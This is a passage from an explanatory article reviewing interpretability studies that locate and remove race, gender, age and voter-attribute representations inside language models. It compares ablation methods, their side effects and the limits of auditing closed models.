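A chatbot may also adapt its answers to hints about who is asking. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) had GPT-4o write conversations in which users mentioned things associated with a race, gender or age group, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games. Matching conversations had neutral remarks instead. No conversation stated the user's demographics, and each ended with a request for five films. Hints that the user was Black or a child significantly changed the recommendations of all five models tested, but hints that the user was white did not significantly change those of any model.

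To find the layers responsible, the researchers copied activations from a conversation with hints into the matching neutral one, one layer at a time, and measured how far this moved the model's next-word probabilities toward those of the conversation with hints. At the most influential layers, they averaged the difference in activations across conversations to get directions for race, gender and age. The size of the difference in a single conversation correlated with how much the model's recommendations changed, by up to 0.87.

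They then used conversations with two kinds of hints and removed one direction at a time from three of the models. GPT-4o labeled each recommended film by its association with a race, gender or age group. Removing a direction significantly reduced the targeted films' share of recommendations in 7 of 18 settings. The table shows the change in share for six of these.

| Model and hints | Direction removed | Strength (α) | Targeted films | Films tagged for the other characteristic | Targeted films at α = 1 |
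|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, race and gender | Gender | 5 | −0.169 | +0.004 | −0.009 |
| Mistral, gender and age | Gender | 5 | −0.039 | −0.003 | −0.005 |
| Mistral, gender and age | Age | 5 | −0.024 | +0.027 | −0.011 |
| Llama, race and gender | Race | 2 | −0.030 | +0.002 | −0.017 |
| Qwen, race and age | Race | 4 | −0.130 | −0.104 | −0.059 |
| Qwen, gender and age | Gender | 5 | −0.030 | −0.128 | +0.018 |

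The first row is the study's clearest case of selective control. The share of gender-tagged films fell by 0.169, or almost one film in each list of five, while the share of race-tagged films hardly changed. Removal was much less selective in Qwen. Removing its race direction reduced age-tagged films nearly as much as race-tagged ones, and removing its gender direction reduced age-tagged films about four times as much as gender-tagged ones.

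Most of these results come from reversing a direction rather than exactly removing it, since α was between 2 and 5. Exact removal in Mistral lowered gender-tagged films by only 0.009, about one film in 22 lists, which was not statistically significant. It significantly reduced the targeted films in three of the 18 settings. The strong effect of reversal in Mistral therefore shows that the direction can control how gendered the recommendations are, but it is weak evidence that Mistral was relying on that direction before the intervention. *Value Entanglement* (2026), a study of how models represent different kinds of good, similarly used α = 2 because single removal gave unreliable results in validation.

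Removing the attribute at high strength also changes the recommendations more broadly. With exact removal, the overlap between the new and original recommendations was 0.76 to 0.89, but at α = 5 it fell to between 0.39 and 0.59. Removing a random direction of the same length is a weak control, because activations usually contain very little of a random direction. Yan and colleagues therefore also tested random changes as large as those made by removing the attribute. At α = 5, these random changes also altered the content of the recommendations, but in Qwen they did not reproduce the drop in targeted films.

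Exactly removing an average direction may have little effect because that direction misses much of what happens in a single conversation. Reconstructing the activation difference for a conversation with two kinds of hints from its own single-hint versions gave a fit of 0.65, where 1 is perfect, but using single-hint versions from another conversation gave only 0.10. So a small effect from removing the average direction does not show that the hints had little influence.

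The experiment also doesn't show whether the models inferred anyone's identity. As the researchers acknowledge, a user who mentions Kwanzaa may get films about Black culture because the conversation is about Black culture. The college experiment is better evidence of inference, because a direction found without using any colleges affected how the models treated colleges. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a more direct way to elicit such inferences. For example, a user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym, and the model then has to fill in the user's gender in an imaginary Wikipedia infobox. This shows what a model can guess, and researchers could then remove the gender direction to test whether the guess affects other answers.

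Removing an attribute inside the model did not always work better than instructing the model to ignore it. Telling Llama to ignore demographics lowered the share of gender- and age-tagged films by 0.054 to 0.076, while removing the corresponding directions did not lower it. But in Mistral, the instruction slightly raised the share of gender-tagged films in the setting where reversing the direction worked best.

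### Choosing which features to remove

Learned features might isolate a characteristic better than one average direction, but researchers must first choose which of the thousands to remove. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) compared two ways of choosing them in Gemma-2-9B. Features can be chosen by correlation, meaning they are active when a particular group is present, or by attribution, meaning they have a large estimated effect on the model's answer.

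The model matched names to races and genders, which tests knowledge, and occupations to races and genders, which invites stereotypes. It also matched occupations to education levels. The researchers removed the top 100 features per layer and measured bias as the distance between the model's answers and a reference distribution. The reference was an even split between groups for race and gender, and the actual education levels of American workers for education.

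| Features removed | Change in bias | Change in accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|
| Race, chosen by attribution | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Gender, chosen by attribution | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Education, chosen by attribution | +75.5% | – |
| Education, chosen by correlation | −30.7% | – |

Removing features chosen by attribution reduced race and gender bias with little loss of knowledge about names. For education, it made the bias much worse, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's" for almost every occupation. Choosing features by correlation worked better for education, but on the race and occupation task it lowered accuracy on names by 14.5% and barely reduced bias.

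The two methods give different results because one selects features that track race and the other, attribution, selects features that affect the answer. A feature can do one without the other. Many of the features that attribution selected responded to formal or technical language rather than to any group. Removing them can reduce stereotyped answers, but it doesn't show that the model had been using race. A test of reliance on race should remove features that both track race and affect the answer, but removing the features that both methods selected increased race bias by more than 95% in some cases.

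The bias score used an even split as its reference for race, so a model that assigned races to engineers at random would appear perfectly unbiased. Accuracy on names helps to detect that kind of damage, but only for names.

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and knowledge of demographics work through separate mechanisms. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about gender in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. They compared sentences such as "The woman is nice, isn't she", where the pronoun follows from the meaning of a word, with sentences such as "The nurse is nice, isn't she", where it follows from a stereotype. The parts of the models that handled the two kinds of sentence overlapped heavily, and removing neurons (individual units of the network) linked to stereotypes sharply reduced correct answers about words such as "woman". Some standard bias tests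 did not detect this damage or scored it as an improvement.

The two studies removed different components from different models, so both findings may be correct. But accuracy on names doesn't measure whether a model still interprets the word "woman" correctly, and a removal that passes one test may fail another.

### Why removing one component may change nothing

In the thesis *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) searched GPT-2 Small, a model released in 2019, for neurons that were much more active for stereotyped sentences than for others. Some were more than 700,000 times as active. Setting the top neurons to zero one at a time changed the likelihood of stereotyped sentences by only 0.01–0.03% on average, and in 41–51% of cases the stereotype became slightly more likely.

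The way D'Souza chose the neurons may partly explain this. A ratio can be very large when its denominator is close to zero, even if the neuron is barely active in either case. In a second experiment, D'Souza avoided this problem by training a classifier to recognize stereotyped sentences from the activations and selecting the neurons that contributed most to its accuracy. Removing about 5% of the neurons reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. But when D'Souza removed a group of influential neurons from GPT-2 itself, the share of cases in which the model preferred the stereotyped sentence fell only from 55.97% to 55.85%. In Llama 3.2 1B, the share fell from 58.22% to 57.68%.

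D'Souza attributes this mainly to redundancy. Suppose 50 neurons each add 0.2 points to the score for "she" after a sentence about a nurse, giving it 10 points, while "he" has 6. Removing one neuron leaves "she" with 9.8 points, so the answer stays the same. Testing all 50 one at a time would change no answers, although together they decide the outcome. A researcher would have to remove at least 21 for "he" to win. A null result for one neuron or feature therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the characteristic. The vote studies had the same problem with party and ideology.

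The classifier's collapse doesn't prove that the information was gone either. If D'Souza did not retrain the classifier after removing neurons, it may have failed only because it relied on those neurons. A retrained classifier might have found the same information elsewhere, as the vote models did when retrained without party identification.

Removing a direction avoids some of this redundancy because it removes what every earlier neuron has contributed to that direction, but later layers can add the information back. Karvonen and Marks guarded against this by intervening at every layer, while Yan and colleagues intervened at only a few. Yan and colleagues also didn't test whether race or gender could still be read from the activations afterwards, so their removals may have hidden a characteristic from one part of the model and left it available to other parts.

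### Voter information that doesn't reach the answer

A model can also hold information about a person that has little effect on its answer. *Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) studied this in election forecasts, using seven open models and six national elections, including those in the United States in 2024 and Germany in 2021. The University of Bayreuth announced the study in July 2026. The personas combined age, gender, education, income and employment with political orientation and views on immigration and inequality.

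The researchers did not remove these attributes. They measured how strongly each persona activated the parts of the model associated with each party:

1. They trained a classifier to recognize each party in a model's activations, using the party's positions from voting-advice websites such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat.
2. Each layer contains thousands of fixed vectors, which it adds to the activations in amounts that depend on the prompt. The researchers selected the vectors most closely aligned with each party's classifier.
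3. They reversed each vector's contribution, as with α = 2 above, and kept the vector only if this made the party's name less likely.
4. They measured how strongly different personas activated the remaining vectors and compared the resulting pattern of party support with election surveys.

These internal estimates were often closer to the surveys than estimates based on the probabilities the model gave to party names. The advantage was largest and most consistent for demographic attributes, especially age, education and employment in the United States and Britain. The advantage varied more between countries for political orientation and opinions. Showing a model the same party positions in the prompt generally helped less, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gain.

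In the university's announcement, Hübner (2026) gives the example of a model that answers "Party X" even though it internally associates the person just as strongly with Party Y. A single answer has to leave out the second party, but this can't fully explain why the internal estimates outperformed the output, because the study compared them with the full set of output probabilities, which could have reflected a tie. Ball and colleagues suggest that weak signals spread across the model get lost when the output concentrates on a few options. Training models to follow instructions seems to contribute, since for most countries the internal estimates outperformed the output more often in instruction-trained models than in the original versions.

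The gains were far from universal. The researchers recommend using the internal estimates when a model's probabilities are spread over many categories, but they developed this rule by looking at cases where those estimates had already done better, so it needs to be tested on new elections.

The study's results suggest that deleting a voter's age from the prompt could change the model's internal estimate of party support without changing its answer, so the flip rate would be zero. Suppressing an age direction inside the model and measuring the party vectors again would show whether age affects them. Checking the answer as well would show whether that effect changes the answer.

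Information that researchers can read from a model may also have almost no effect on its output. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) found a small component in Mistral-7B whose activations for different demographic groups were arranged much like the groups' real opinions in Pew surveys. Yet replacing a person's whole identity in the prompt moved the predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. A classifier using that component's activations came 21–31% closer to the real answers than the model did, although it had the advantage of training on survey data from other groups.

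Some information inside a model has no visible effect in ordinary use but could have one. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, changed only the names in mortgage applications and found no racial gap in the models' decisions. The models still represented race internally, and amplifying that signal could reverse decisions. Exact removal, unlike amplification, tests whether the signal already affects decisions. An auditor who finds such a signal has reason to repeat the test with other prompts, especially since Karvonen and Marks found gaps once they added a company description.

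### Who can run the test

Internal ablation requires access to a model's weights, or at least to its activations while it runs. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash after adding a description of Meta to the prompt, but they could try their remedy only on open models. The companies could run the same test on their own systems. The experiments described here used open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and the results differed widely between Mistral, Llama and Qwen, so they may not hold for larger models.

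An outside auditor of a closed model can only edit prompts. In the hiring example, the auditor can replace Howard with Georgetown and check whether the decision changes. This test can reveal unequal treatment of the two colleges' graduates, but not whether it happens because the model has inferred their race.
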